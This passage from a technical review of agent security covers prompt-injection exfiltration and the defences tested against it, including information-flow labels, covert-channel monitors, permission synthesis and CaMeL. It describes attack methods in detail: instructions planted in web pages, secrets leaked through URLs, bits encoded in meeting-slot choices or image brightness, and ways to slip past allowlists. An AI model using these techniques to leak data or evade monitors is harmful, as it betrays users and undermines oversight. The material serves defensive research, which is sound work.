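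The loss depended on how the agents were arranged. With four secret calls per task, routing everything through a central coordinator lost about five percentage points more than the best possible arrangement, because the coordinator picked up labels unrelated to its own work. Letting every agent talk directly to every other matched the best arrangement. But somebody has to monitor each direct link, and the number of links grows quickly, from 10 for five agents to 190 for twenty. Using more agents and concentrating the secret calls in a few of them also reduced the loss.

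Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent the loss. This follows from their set-up, which counts each secret call as a loss in itself. Four in twenty calls are secret, so the loss can't fall below 20 per cent under any arrangement. The comparison between arrangements is more informative, though it is unknown how many of the affected calls a real policy would block.

### Who may remove a label

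If labels only accumulate, someone must be able to remove them. Declassification is an authorised exception that lets specified sensitive data go to a less trusted place. Endorsement is the equivalent exception for trust, and it lets the system treat an outside document as reliable for a stated purpose. The appointment needs a declassification because the user is willing to tell the stranger about one free hour on Tuesday but not about the rest of the week.

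It is hard to decide who should grant the exception. If the user does, they have to approve messages one at a time. A written rule could grant it instead, and *SafeFlow* (2026), a system for groups of agents, requires one. A model may provide evidence that a release is harmless, but it can't authorise the release by itself, and a configured prohibition overrides its assessment. This keeps the decision outside the model, but an engineer must foresee the kinds of release that users will want.

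Other designs let a model decide whether to release an output. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model call receives the protected records and the proposed output, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. The narrow task and fixed inputs make it harder to fool than the agent, and tests of the system found very low leakage. Its designers acknowledge that a wrong answer could leak data. The rule also permits a release only if the output does not derive from a secret record, but the checker judges only whether the output is semantically unrelated to the secrets. For example, an agent could use a password to choose the day in "Tuesday at three", and the checker could approve the output because its meaning is unrelated to the password.

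More precise tracking would reduce the number of exceptions. One method in the FIDES paper finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, so that it carries fewer labels. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much information flows from each labelled token to each output token, but it still relies on a language model to allow or deny the action based on that estimate. Fernandes and colleagues suggest using signed documents as evidence for an exception, but warn that a signature establishes who wrote a document, not whether it is safe to follow.

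### The channels an agent may use

Many of the ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook because they don't look like sending. For example, a request to read a web page sends the page's address to the site's owner. An agent with permission to fetch pages can put a secret in that address, and the owner can read it in the server's records. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible routes "almost limitless".

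| Allowed channel | How data leaves | A narrower rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved recipient | In the message, or in a choice the message reports | Fix the form of the message |
| Approved website | The agent uploads to an account the attacker holds there | Approve the account as well as the site |
| Web address | The agent requests a page whose address contains the data | Permit only addresses that a trusted source supplied |
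| Name lookup | The computer looks up a host name containing the data, and the attacker runs the server that answers | Look up approved names only |
| Link preview or image | An app loads the address by itself when it displays the agent's text | Turn off automatic loading |
| Public comment or code contribution | Anyone can read it | Never open private data in a session that can publish |
| Log | The agent writes data where less trusted people can read it | Restrict who reads the log |

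Researchers have used several of these channels against products. Fernandes and colleagues' cases include a hidden image whose address carried ChatGPT users' conversations and a name lookup that Claude Code triggered with a harmless-looking network command. According to Willison, vendors promptly fixed nearly all the leaks of this type that he had collected, usually by blocking the channel. This is conventional engineering, and it works for a known channel in one product, but it doesn't help a user who connects tools from several suppliers, because no supplier controls the combination.

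The narrower rules in the table are useful, and most have few drawbacks. The rule for approved recipients is the exception, because the recipient is supposed to receive a message and somebody has to choose what it contains.

### How much a harmless choice can carry

Suppose a stranger offers eight meeting slots and asks the assistant to pick one. Hidden instructions tell the assistant to choose the slot according to the next three binary digits of a secret key. The user wants to answer the stranger, and the reply "Thursday at ten" looks ordinary, but it reveals those three digits.

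A choice among n equally available options carries log₂ n bits. A choice among eight calendar slots therefore carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and sending a 128-bit key takes 43 such choices (128 ÷ 3 ≈ 42.7). A busy calendar lowers the rate, and a model that encodes carelessly adds errors. Base64, a common encoding that uses letters, digits and a few symbols, carries 6 bits per character, so the same key fits into 22 characters of a single web address.

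The only way to stop all leakage through the offered slot is to leave the model no choice that the stranger can observe, for instance by having ordinary code offer the earliest free slot. Even then, whether the assistant replies can leak one bit. So a company can't guarantee that nothing leaks if its assistant makes decisions and reports them to outsiders.

Limiting the rate is more realistic. If the assistant may arrange only one meeting a day with outsiders, the key takes 43 days to leak, and replacing it weekly keeps an attacker from getting more than 21 bits of any one key. This doesn't protect short secrets. Five choices are enough to leak a four-digit code, and one is enough to leak whether the company is about to be sold, which can't be changed the way a key can.

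### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested the much cruder route through web addresses. They built an agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that they ran locally. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The system fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context, which also contained a secret. The page contained an instruction to "verify connectivity" first by sending the attacker's server a request with the secret in the address.

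The tests varied where the instruction appeared (title, description, body or link text), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was instructed to send the secret whole or in four fragments. Each of the 16 configurations had 30 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 per cent). In 95 per cent of these successful attacks, the user received an ordinary summary with no sign of trouble. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

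Sending the secret whole worked more often, with contact in 238 of 240 runs, compared with 185 of 240 for fragments. Fragments are harder to spot, because each request contains only a few characters that could pass for routine statistics. How much harder is uncertain, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It puts the chance of sensitive data appearing in the first request at 26.3 per cent and in the first three at 15.8 per cent, but by its own definition the second figure can't be lower than the first.

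The researchers then tried defences on one configuration, 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and markers together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
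| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |

The result for approved domains is good evidence for the conventional position. The model was fooled every time, but the attack still failed because the check ran outside the model. However, the attacker's domain in this test was evil-collector.net, which the researchers chose because no sensible list would include it. So the experiment shows that a list of approved domains stops leaks to domains that aren't on it. It did not test an attacker with an account on an approved site, and Lan and colleagues mention compromised sites and redirects through trusted ones as ways past the list. The result for the word filter is harder to interpret, since a filter that blocks requests after the model has made them should not reduce how often the model tries.

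The 88 per cent figure does not show how current products would perform, because the researchers put the secret straight into the context, gave the model almost no protective instructions and used one small model. They suspect stronger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, however, flagship models attempted the planted action about a third as often as cheaper ones. Neither study measured leaks through name lookups or timing.

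### A monitor for hidden data

An allowlist of destinations doesn't stop data from leaking to an approved destination, and a password scanner misses passwords that aren't in readable form. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, addresses leaks that get past both. He assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, and attempts to limit how many hidden bits get out.

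All outgoing text passes through one checkpoint. The first stage removes carriers that have no legitimate use, such as invisible characters and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Later stages standardize spacing and punctuation and replace synonyms with a single word, so that the choice between "big" and "large" no longer carries a bit. Each destination also has a budget of suspicious bits that refills at a fixed rate. When a message exceeds the budget, the monitor delays or cancels it. This follows Lampson's easier alternative to closing a channel, which is to limit its capacity.

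Metere wrote fifteen programs that hide data in text, images or sound, along with decoders to recover it, and measured how much information got past the monitor. In its default setting, the monitor removed an average of 60.2 per cent of the text channels' capacity. Four text channels, including spacing, synonyms and encoded blobs, lost no capacity because the default setting only logs them, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. When every stage was set to enforce, the reduction was 100 per cent, but this setting also rewrites wording, may hold back ordinary attachments and releases messages at fixed intervals to hide timing.

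Even then, one image channel remains, because an agent can encode data in the overall brightness of each picture it sends. Forcing all pictures to the same brightness would ruin them, so the monitor rounds brightness to eight levels. That still leaves 3 bits per image, the same as the eight meeting slots. Metere reports this as a bound and states that the decision to send or not always leaks one bit.

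He tested his own company's software against encoders he had written himself, so the 100 per cent result shows only that the monitor defeats those encoders. Data encoded in the choice of meeting slot would probably still get through. The monitor can reword "Thursday at ten" to remove information hidden in the phrasing, but it must keep the day and time for the message to serve its purpose. Such a short, ordinary sentence also uses little of the budget.

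### Removing a condition of the attack

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent lacks any one of the three, a stranger's instructions can't make it leak the user's data, however well they fool the model, so this approach avoids the problem of measuring leaks. Willison says in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* that the way to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. He rejects defences that only make a successful attack unlikely, because an attacker who can keep trying will find the one attempt in a hundred that works.

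Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of changing state, because the trifecta covers only data theft and an injected instruction might also delete files. In a later update, he said that the rule wrongly treats combining A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if strangers can steer its actions.

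Meta's main example, an email assistant, shows what is lost by removing A, B or C. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. That suits somebody who writes mostly to colleagues, but a sales office needs to read mail from people it doesn't know, and even a colleague may forward a stranger's text. Without B, the assistant has no access to the mailbox, so Meta's example for this case is a test environment. Without C, it can read and summarise everything and draft replies, but a person has to send them. This last version is useful and the best compromise for most users, but it can't handle mail unattended.

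Other jobs fit more easily. Meta's research assistant browses freely in a sandbox without the user's logins or files, which rules out only research that draws on private documents. Its internal coding agent can change production systems but reads only material by approved authors, so it can't act on a bug report from an unknown customer. The travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's details, so a person confirms each booking, and the assistant may open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, which stops it from writing a passport number into an address. Its choice among eight permitted links would still convey 3 bits of information to anyone who could see which one it opened.

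Meta also counts the email assistant as lacking C if it can send only to trusted recipients. This standard is looser than Willison's because it leaves a channel open, and the channel's safety depends on who can read the trusted recipients' mail. The rule also leaves a gap because it applies only within a single session. Lampson required a confined program to forget everything between calls, but many agents keep a long-term memory. An agent could store a secret during a session with private data and send it in a later one with internet access, even though each session had only two of the properties. Closing that gap requires wiping the memory or labelling what goes into it, and labels again raise the question of who may remove them.

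Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It also concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some sought-after uses, such as background processes, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

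## Attempts to write exact permissions for tasks given in plain language

Least privilege, capabilities and information-flow labels all need someone to list what the agent may do. A phone app's developer can do that once, because the app always does the same few things. But a user who gives an agent a one-sentence task hasn't written such a list, and no developer could have written it in advance. Researchers have therefore tried to derive the permissions automatically, usually with another language model. This works fairly well when the user states the goal clearly, and less well when the task calls for judgement or depends on something the agent hasn't read yet.

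### Why a phone app's permission list doesn't carry over

On Android, the makers of the operating system define permissions, the app's developer picks some of them, and the user approves them. A reviewer can read the app's code to check whether it needs each permission. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* observes that a general agent has no app developer and no program to inspect, only the user's sentence. Its example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The least-privilege policy, which nobody could have written before the user typed the request, lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box.

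The user might then ask the same agent to summarise the issue, which requires different permissions. The safe procedure is to wipe the agent's context and derive a new policy, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps its context, the system has to derive the new policy while that context includes strangers' comments.

Some requests contain almost no information about which tools the agent will need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tells an agent to do whatever an email headed "TODOs for the week" asks. At first the agent needs permission only to find that email. The email then asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs three more tools. It learns this from the text of an email, which is also where an attacker would put a request for more tools.

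Phones also ask the user for permission when an app requests something, such as the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that this suits apps because they request only a handful of resources. An agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single task, and a user who has to approve or deny access to each one gets little benefit from automation.

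### The semantic gap

Even a user who stated every rule would state it in terms a reference monitor can't check. "Share nothing sensitive" is a rule about meaning, but the monitor receives a function name with some values, a shell command or a click at a point on the screen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch the semantic gap. Older systems have layers that help to bridge it. The operating system controls which files a browser may write to, and the browser, which has information about websites, controls which cookies are sent to each one. An agent turns a sentence into low-level actions with no layer in between where an engineer could state a rule about things like comments or customers.

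The gap is widest for agents that operate a screen, since the same click can send a message or close a window. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, addresses this by applying its rules to the requests that the browser sends to a website, because a request to post a comment looks different from a request to read one. It relies on the site's developers to supply information about those requests.

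The gap is narrower when the agent uses tools with well-defined inputs. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of a purchasing agent that may approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, and needs a person's approval above $10,000. If a planted instruction makes the agent approve $1.2 million, a few lines of ordinary code reject the payment. But according to the article, code can't make some decisions by comparing values, such as whether an email is phishing. A model has to make those decisions, and the company can only limit the damage from wrong ones. Deciding whether a message is sensitive or operational also requires a model.

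### One task at four levels of detail

A user asks an email assistant to read today's mail and forward the operational messages to the chief of staff. A policy for this request could be written at four levels of detail.

| The policy permits | Attacks that pass | Legitimate work that fails | Who decides what is operational |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All mail actions | Theft, deletion, a hidden rule that copies future mail to the attacker | None | The model, unchecked |
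| Reading and sending | Sending any message to anyone | Marking forwarded messages as done | The model, unchecked |
| Reading, and sending only to the chief of staff | Fake or confidential messages sent to the chief of staff | Forwarding to a deputy while the chief of staff is away | The model, unchecked |
| Reading, and sending only operational messages to the chief of staff | Harmful messages that fit the definition of "operational" | Forwarding operational messages that the definition misses | Whoever writes or applies the definition |

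Conventional engineering handles everything up to and including the rule about the recipient, using only a list of functions and one address. The user said "chief of staff", so the system has to find the actual email address. It should get this from the company directory, because if it searches the mail instead, a stranger can sign a message as the new chief of staff and supply their own address.

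Code can restrict the assistant to operational messages only if somebody defines "operational". An administrator might define it as mail from ten internal addresses, but that would block a supplier's first warning about a failed delivery and let through a resignation letter from one of the ten. The user could judge each message, but that is most of the work they wanted to hand over. A second model could judge the messages, but it would have to read the stranger's text, so the stranger could try to fool it too. A sensible developer would probably stop at the recipient rule and accept that the chief of staff will sometimes receive the wrong mail.

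The developer could also limit how much the assistant reads. For example, the mail tool could remove account numbers before it returns a message. This reduces what a fooled assistant can leak, though somebody must still decide which details the assistant can do without. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists limiting what the assistant reads as one of five places to apply least privilege. The other four are which tools are visible, whether a tool is needed at the current step, the values in a call and the authority of sub-agents.

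### When a policy is correct

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a test of whether a formal policy P captures a plain-language instruction N. The two must agree on every authorisation decision, in every state that the system can reach:

N permits action a in state s ⇔ P permits action a in state s, for all a and all reachable s.

A policy fails the test if P permits an action that N doesn't, which grants too much, or if P forbids an action that N permits, which blocks useful work. One policy can do both. For example, the rule that limits the assistant to the chief of staff lets it forward a private letter that isn't operational, and stops it from writing to the deputy even if the user would have wanted that.

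Nobody can run this test directly, because no program can reliably compute what the plain-language task N permits, as code can for P. The words in N are ambiguous, and the user may never have considered the case at hand. A developer could ask a language model to interpret N, but then the test result would sometimes be wrong.

Fernandes and colleagues therefore propose three ways to relax the test, and treat each as an open research problem. In the first, grounding, someone defines the terms in advance, such as which data counts as sensitive and which sites are trusted, and the test checks only whether the instruction N and the policy P agree under those definitions. The second, checkability, restricts how N or P can be written so that the two can be compared reliably. For example, a user might fill in a form with a sender, a subject and a recipient. The third concerns synthesis, the step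 that translates N into P. The translator would come with a limit on how far P can depart from N, and would refine P as the task develops.

Each relaxation has a drawback. If the administrator's ten addresses define "operational", a policy can pass the test perfectly and still let the agent forward the resignation letter. With a form, users can no longer ask for whatever they want in their own words, which is much of an agent's appeal. A limit on the departure from N would be the most valuable of the three, but it's hard to see how anyone would measure the departure without first deciding what N permits.

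The word "least" causes another difficulty, because a task may have several minimal sets of permissions. The assistant could do its job with permission to read mail and write to the chief of staff, or with permission to create a forwarding rule on the mail server. Neither set contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases like this and describes how MiniScope, a 2025 framework by Zhu and colleagues, handles them. MiniScope starts from OAuth scopes, the units of access that online services grant to other software, and orders them by which scope includes which. It then uses an integer program, here an optimisation over yes-or-no choices, to pick a set with the lowest total weight. Its designers don't discuss whether more than one set could have that weight.

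MiniScope's advantage is that nobody has to write the hierarchy by hand. But scopes can't express a rule that the service doesn't offer. If the mail service has a scope for sending but not for sending to one particular person, the best MiniScope can do is let the assistant read mail and send messages to anyone.

### Letting a model write the policy

Progent can express finer rules because it checks the values in each tool call. A rule might allow the Slack message tool only when the recipient is "alice". Any call that matches no rule fails. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. As the agent works, the model may propose changes to the policy based on what the tools return.

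Shi and colleagues don't trust those proposals. They write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied) checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A policy change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval, which the operator can leave to a person or to a fixed setting. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if planted text has fooled the model that writes the policy. However, this doesn't ensure that the first policy was right.

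*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a design tested on a Linux computer. A policy model writes the policy once per task, using the request and whatever context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It never receives the body of an email. The model gives a reason for each rule so that a person can audit the policy, and ordinary code then enforces it.

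Newer designs also set limits before the agent reads anything. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a system for coding agents uses a predicted list of permissions as the maximum for the whole task, and sub-agents can receive only permissions within that maximum. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) has a model list the tools that the objective plausibly needs and blocks the rest. The model also records which calls depend on the results of others, so that an agent can't skip a required step.

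### Useful work that these policies block

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave their agent 20 invented tasks involving files and email, such as backing up important documents, and ran each task five times. The agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0.0 |

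With Conseca, the agent completed two fewer tasks than it did with no policy, about the same loss as under a crude ban on deletion. Conseca's policies blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent didn't find another way to finish. The policy that blocked all writing scored zero because every task chosen for the test required writing something.

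Progent left the task completion rate roughly unchanged on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, completed fewer tasks and let more attacks through, because it couldn't forbid one recipient while allowing another. These results are good evidence for detailed permissions, but the benchmark suits the method because many of its requests state a clear goal, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. They also allowed the common read-only tools from the start, so the generated policies didn't have to predict what the agent would need to look up.

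Predicting what a particular person would permit is harder. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people which data a future assistant should share in various situations, then trained a system to predict their answers. It combined each person's earlier choices with those of similar people and was right 85.1 per cent of the time. Without any earlier choices from the person, accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and answers about one to four earlier requests added 10.8 percentage points. The system reached 94.4 per cent on the predictions it was most confident about, but relying only on those would leave the remaining decisions to the user.

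The overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between wrongly sharing data and wrongly withholding it. The reported precision was 92.8 per cent and the recall 85.2 per cent. If a positive prediction means permission to share, these figures imply that the system wrongly withheld data in about 10 per cent of all decisions and wrongly shared it in just under 5 per cent. Wrong sharing was rarer partly because people usually agreed to share. The system would still have released about 15 per cent of the data that people wanted to withhold. The participants also often gave too much or too little access themselves, so even a perfect prediction of their answers wouldn't produce least privilege.

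### Access that these policies grant by mistake

Progent's tests on AgentDojo used GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the policies.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only | 2.5% |
| Policy updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Policy updates, with a careful human reviewer | 0% |

Automatically approving policy updates did better than keeping the first policy fixed. Most updates removed permissions, for instance by ruling out every Slack recipient except the user once the agent had looked up the user's name, and only 6 per cent added them. When other models wrote the policies, the attack success rate stayed below 5 per cent. Progent also helped agents that already resisted most attacks, reducing the rate for one based on Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

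The zero depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that the reviewer has strong security awareness and would never permit payments to arbitrary recipients or add a malicious address to the list. The result therefore shows that correct approvals are enough, but it doesn't show that users would give them. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel, because they don't claim that Progent stops attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. Excluding these attacks is fair in a test of Progent, but they are the kind that permission scoping doesn't stop.

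On ASB, another benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed. Hand-written rules, which drew on knowledge the model lacked, stopped these too. Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks on the model that writes the policies, including text that told it to permit the attacker's tools. These raised the success rate only slightly, which is encouraging, but two of the three used fixed wording, and a determined attacker would try many variations.

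Tsai and Bagdasarian's evidence on security is more limited because they planted only one email, which contained an instruction to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent followed the instruction even when the user had asked it only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one in which the user had told the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails.

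The sample policy shows how a rule about meaning can turn into a weaker rule about text. The request was to answer urgent work emails. The generated rule requires the word "urgent" in the reply's subject, so a fooled agent could put "urgent" in the subject of any message and send it to any colleague. The rule also requires the recipient's address to contain "@work.com", but the printed pattern doesn't require the address to end there, so it would accept eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. Both requirements look reasonable at a glance, and an auditor who read only the model's stated reasons would probably miss the mistakes.

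Fixing the policy early can also leave gaps. In the design with the list of plausible tools, the model restricts a value only if the user's objective determines it, and does not restrict values that the agent will look up. If the assistant has to look up the chief of staff's address, this stage permits sending to anyone, and a later check would have to catch the stranger's address. The operator must also decide whether to allow a call or treat it as out of scope when a generated rule fails to run.

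A stricter policy writer grants fewer unnecessary permissions but leaves out more of those a task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports on a study in which leading models left out needed permissions while also granting unused or sensitive ones. Models also show poor judgement about privilege when they choose tools. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases, in a test with 544 scenarios. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes similar findings from the ToolPrivBench benchmark, where agents did this more often after a temporary failure. ToolPrivBench's human reviewers discarded cases in which it was unclear which tool had the lower privilege, so real tasks may be harder to judge.

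An agent can also keep a permission it no longer needs. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call from maintaining least privilege throughout a task. An assistant that needed the calendar for its first step may still have access to it ten steps later, when it opens a stranger's email. Progent's updates can remove such a permission, but only if the model detects that the agent no longer needs it.

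### Limiting which tools the model sees

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, label each tool as low, medium or high risk. They hide a risky tool from the agent until the tool is on the chosen route to the goal and a trusted step has recorded an authorisation, such as confirmation of the recipient. While an assistant is summarising an email, the tool for sending mail stays hidden, so a planted instruction can't make the assistant send anything.

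To choose a route, the system adds the cost of each step to a penalty for risk:

score = total cost + λ × total risk,

where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator sets λ, and the lowest score wins. With λ at 0.5, the system sometimes chose a short route through a tool it had no authorisation to show. It then stopped, and half of the tasks that required an authorised action failed. With λ at 2, it took the longer route through the authorisation step and completed them all.

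Iyer and Babu tested this on an artificial set of 100 tools, with 240 attacks on each method. Their simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the tool that the instruction required.

| Tools shown to the agent | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| All 100 | 100% |
| Ten, chosen by keyword | 100% |
| Those needed for the next step, ignoring risk | 25% |
| Those needed for the next step, with the risk and authorisation checks | 0% |

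Seven commercially hosted models produced the same 25 and 0 per cent under the last two methods. The 0 per cent follows from the design, because the software doesn't let an agent call a hidden tool. The researchers also gave the system each task's goal in formal terms and labelled the tools by hand, so the experiment didn't test the step of this approach that would be hardest in practice, working out the goal from the user's words.

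The protection fails if the attacker's text can set the authorisation, for example if the system accepts an email's own claim that the user has confirmed the recipient. It also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool that is legitimately visible to the agent, because the system doesn't check the values in the call. It would therefore work very well for an assistant that only summarises mail, but an assistant that forwards mail needs the sending tool, so it would still require a separate rule about the recipient.

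### A model inside the defence

Conventional security was appealing partly because it didn't depend on a model's judgement. Progent and Conseca enforce their policies with ordinary code, but a model writes those policies. Fernandes and colleagues object that this makes the model part of the trusted computing base, although nobody can specify exactly what it should produce or prove that it will. Having an engineer write the policies doesn't solve the problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on hand-written policies being correct and complete, and people make mistakes too. An engineer also can't write a new policy for every request a user types.

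The best reply is that an attacker can't tell the model what to permit if the model writes the policy before it sees any untrusted text. The policy may still contain mistakes, but they would help the attacker only by chance. Progent's 2.5 per cent with the first policy alone supports this. A model that reads a stranger's email and then decides whether an action is safe is a much better target.

This protection depends on what the developer counts as trusted. Conseca treats file names as trusted, but whoever sends an attachment can choose its name. Users also paste strangers' text into their own requests. An attacker who can guess a common request could also run the same model on it many times to look for a recurring mistake, such as the badly written address pattern.

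Timing doesn't help when the agent has to read something before anyone can know which permissions it needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, and they admit that their policy writer has little basis for predicting the actions involved. Progent can refuse all new permissions, but then such a task may fail. It can approve them all, but then an attacker may gain permissions by planting text. It can also ask the user, who then has to tell the manager's instructions from an attacker's.

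## Experiments with agents whose limits are enforced outside the model

A policy fixed in advance limits what an agent can do, but the model still chooses among the permitted actions after reading untrusted text. Some researchers have built agents that take this choice away from the model. Others track where data came from and block actions based on its source. Their tests are the best evidence that conventional engineering can protect an agent even when an attacker fools its model, though the protected agents fail to complete many ordinary tasks.

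### How the tests work

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with mail, calendar and files. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file, and 35 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 949 attack cases. In each case, the software puts the attacker's text in something the agent will read, lets the agent work with simulated tools, and checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

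Researchers report both the attack success rate and the share of user tasks the agent completes. Neither figure means much alone. For example, an agent that refused every task would have an attack success rate of zero.

AgentDojo's usual attack is a block of text, signed with the user's name, that tells the assistant to do something else before the user's task. The wording is almost the same in every case, so a filter can score well by recognising it, and some recent models ignore it even without a defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and found that GPT-5.5, with no defence, fell for none of the 949 attacks. They warn that this doesn't show immunity, because large-scale tests with adaptive attackers have found successful attacks on every leading model. A low success rate for the standard attack may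 reflect the model or the attack's age rather than the defence.

AgentDojo is still the common starting point, but newer benchmarks extend it. AgentDyn (2026) adds 60 more open-ended tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life. DTap (2026) simulates more than fifty environments modelled on products such as Google Workspace and PayPal. AutoDojo (2026) keeps the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but replaces the fixed attack with one that adapts.

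### CaMeL on the email assistant

CaMeL, the defence from Google DeepMind, separates the model that plans from the model that reads. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on a design he proposed in 2023. When the user asks the email assistant to forward today's operational messages to the chief of staff, a privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, which might look like this:

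```
chief = look_up_in_directory("chief of staff")
for message in get_todays_mail():
    if ask_reader("Is this operational?", message) == "yes":
        forward(message, to=chief)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls a second, quarantined model, which reads the message but has no tools and must answer in the form the program specifies, here yes or no. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It records the source of each value and who may read that value, and it checks those records against a policy before each tool call.

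Now a stranger writes an email telling the assistant to send a contract to an outside address. The privileged model never sees the email. The quarantined model does, and may be completely fooled, but it can only answer yes or no. No line of the program sends anything to the stranger, so the theft fails even though neither model recognised the attack.

The interpreter's records matter when the program has to take a value from untrusted text. In one of Willison's examples, the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The quarantined model extracts the address, so an attacker who can write in that email can replace it with another. Willison's 2023 design had the two models but didn't track where values came from, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter records that the address came from an email,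 and the policy can allow known addresses and require the user to confirm any other.

CaMeL therefore has two protections. The fixed program prevents actions that the user's request didn't call for, and the policy check covers the values in the remaining actions. Some of the experiments below used only the fixed program.

Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, wrote that CaMeL seemed to be an important advance and quoted a press account that credits it to established security principles. The account is right about the principles, but a company can't get this protection by configuring the access controls it already owns, because someone must rebuild the agent around an interpreter.

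### Why Schulhoff's correction matters

Schulhoff originally argued that an attack would work against CaMeL when an assistant has to forward mail, but in February 2026 he added a note saying that he had mischaracterised the original implementation and that the attack doesn't work against it. He had described CaMeL as a system that decides from the request which permissions a task needs. On that description, an assistant that only summarises mail gets permission to read and can't leak anything by email. An assistant that forwards mail also needs permission to send, and a stranger can then misuse both permissions by emailing it instructions.

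He was describing permission scoping, in which the same model reads the stranger's message and then picks the next action, whereas in CaMeL the model that picks the actions never reads the message. His main example of a case that CaMeL couldn't handle was the forwarding task, but CaMeL stops the theft in that task.

One of his objections still holds after the correction. He wrote that it is sometimes impossible to know in advance everything a task will need. CaMeL has a form of the same difficulty, because the privileged model has to write the whole program before any mail has been opened.

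### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and defeated most of them in more than 90 per cent of attempts. Schulhoff, a co-author, bases his criticism of guardrails on this paper. The attackers had full knowledge of each defence, plenty of computing power and, in some tests, help from human experts. But all twelve defences relied on prompts, training the model or filtering text, and none limited what a fooled agent could do. The paper is therefore strong evidence against trusting the model, but its results don't bear on CaMeL.

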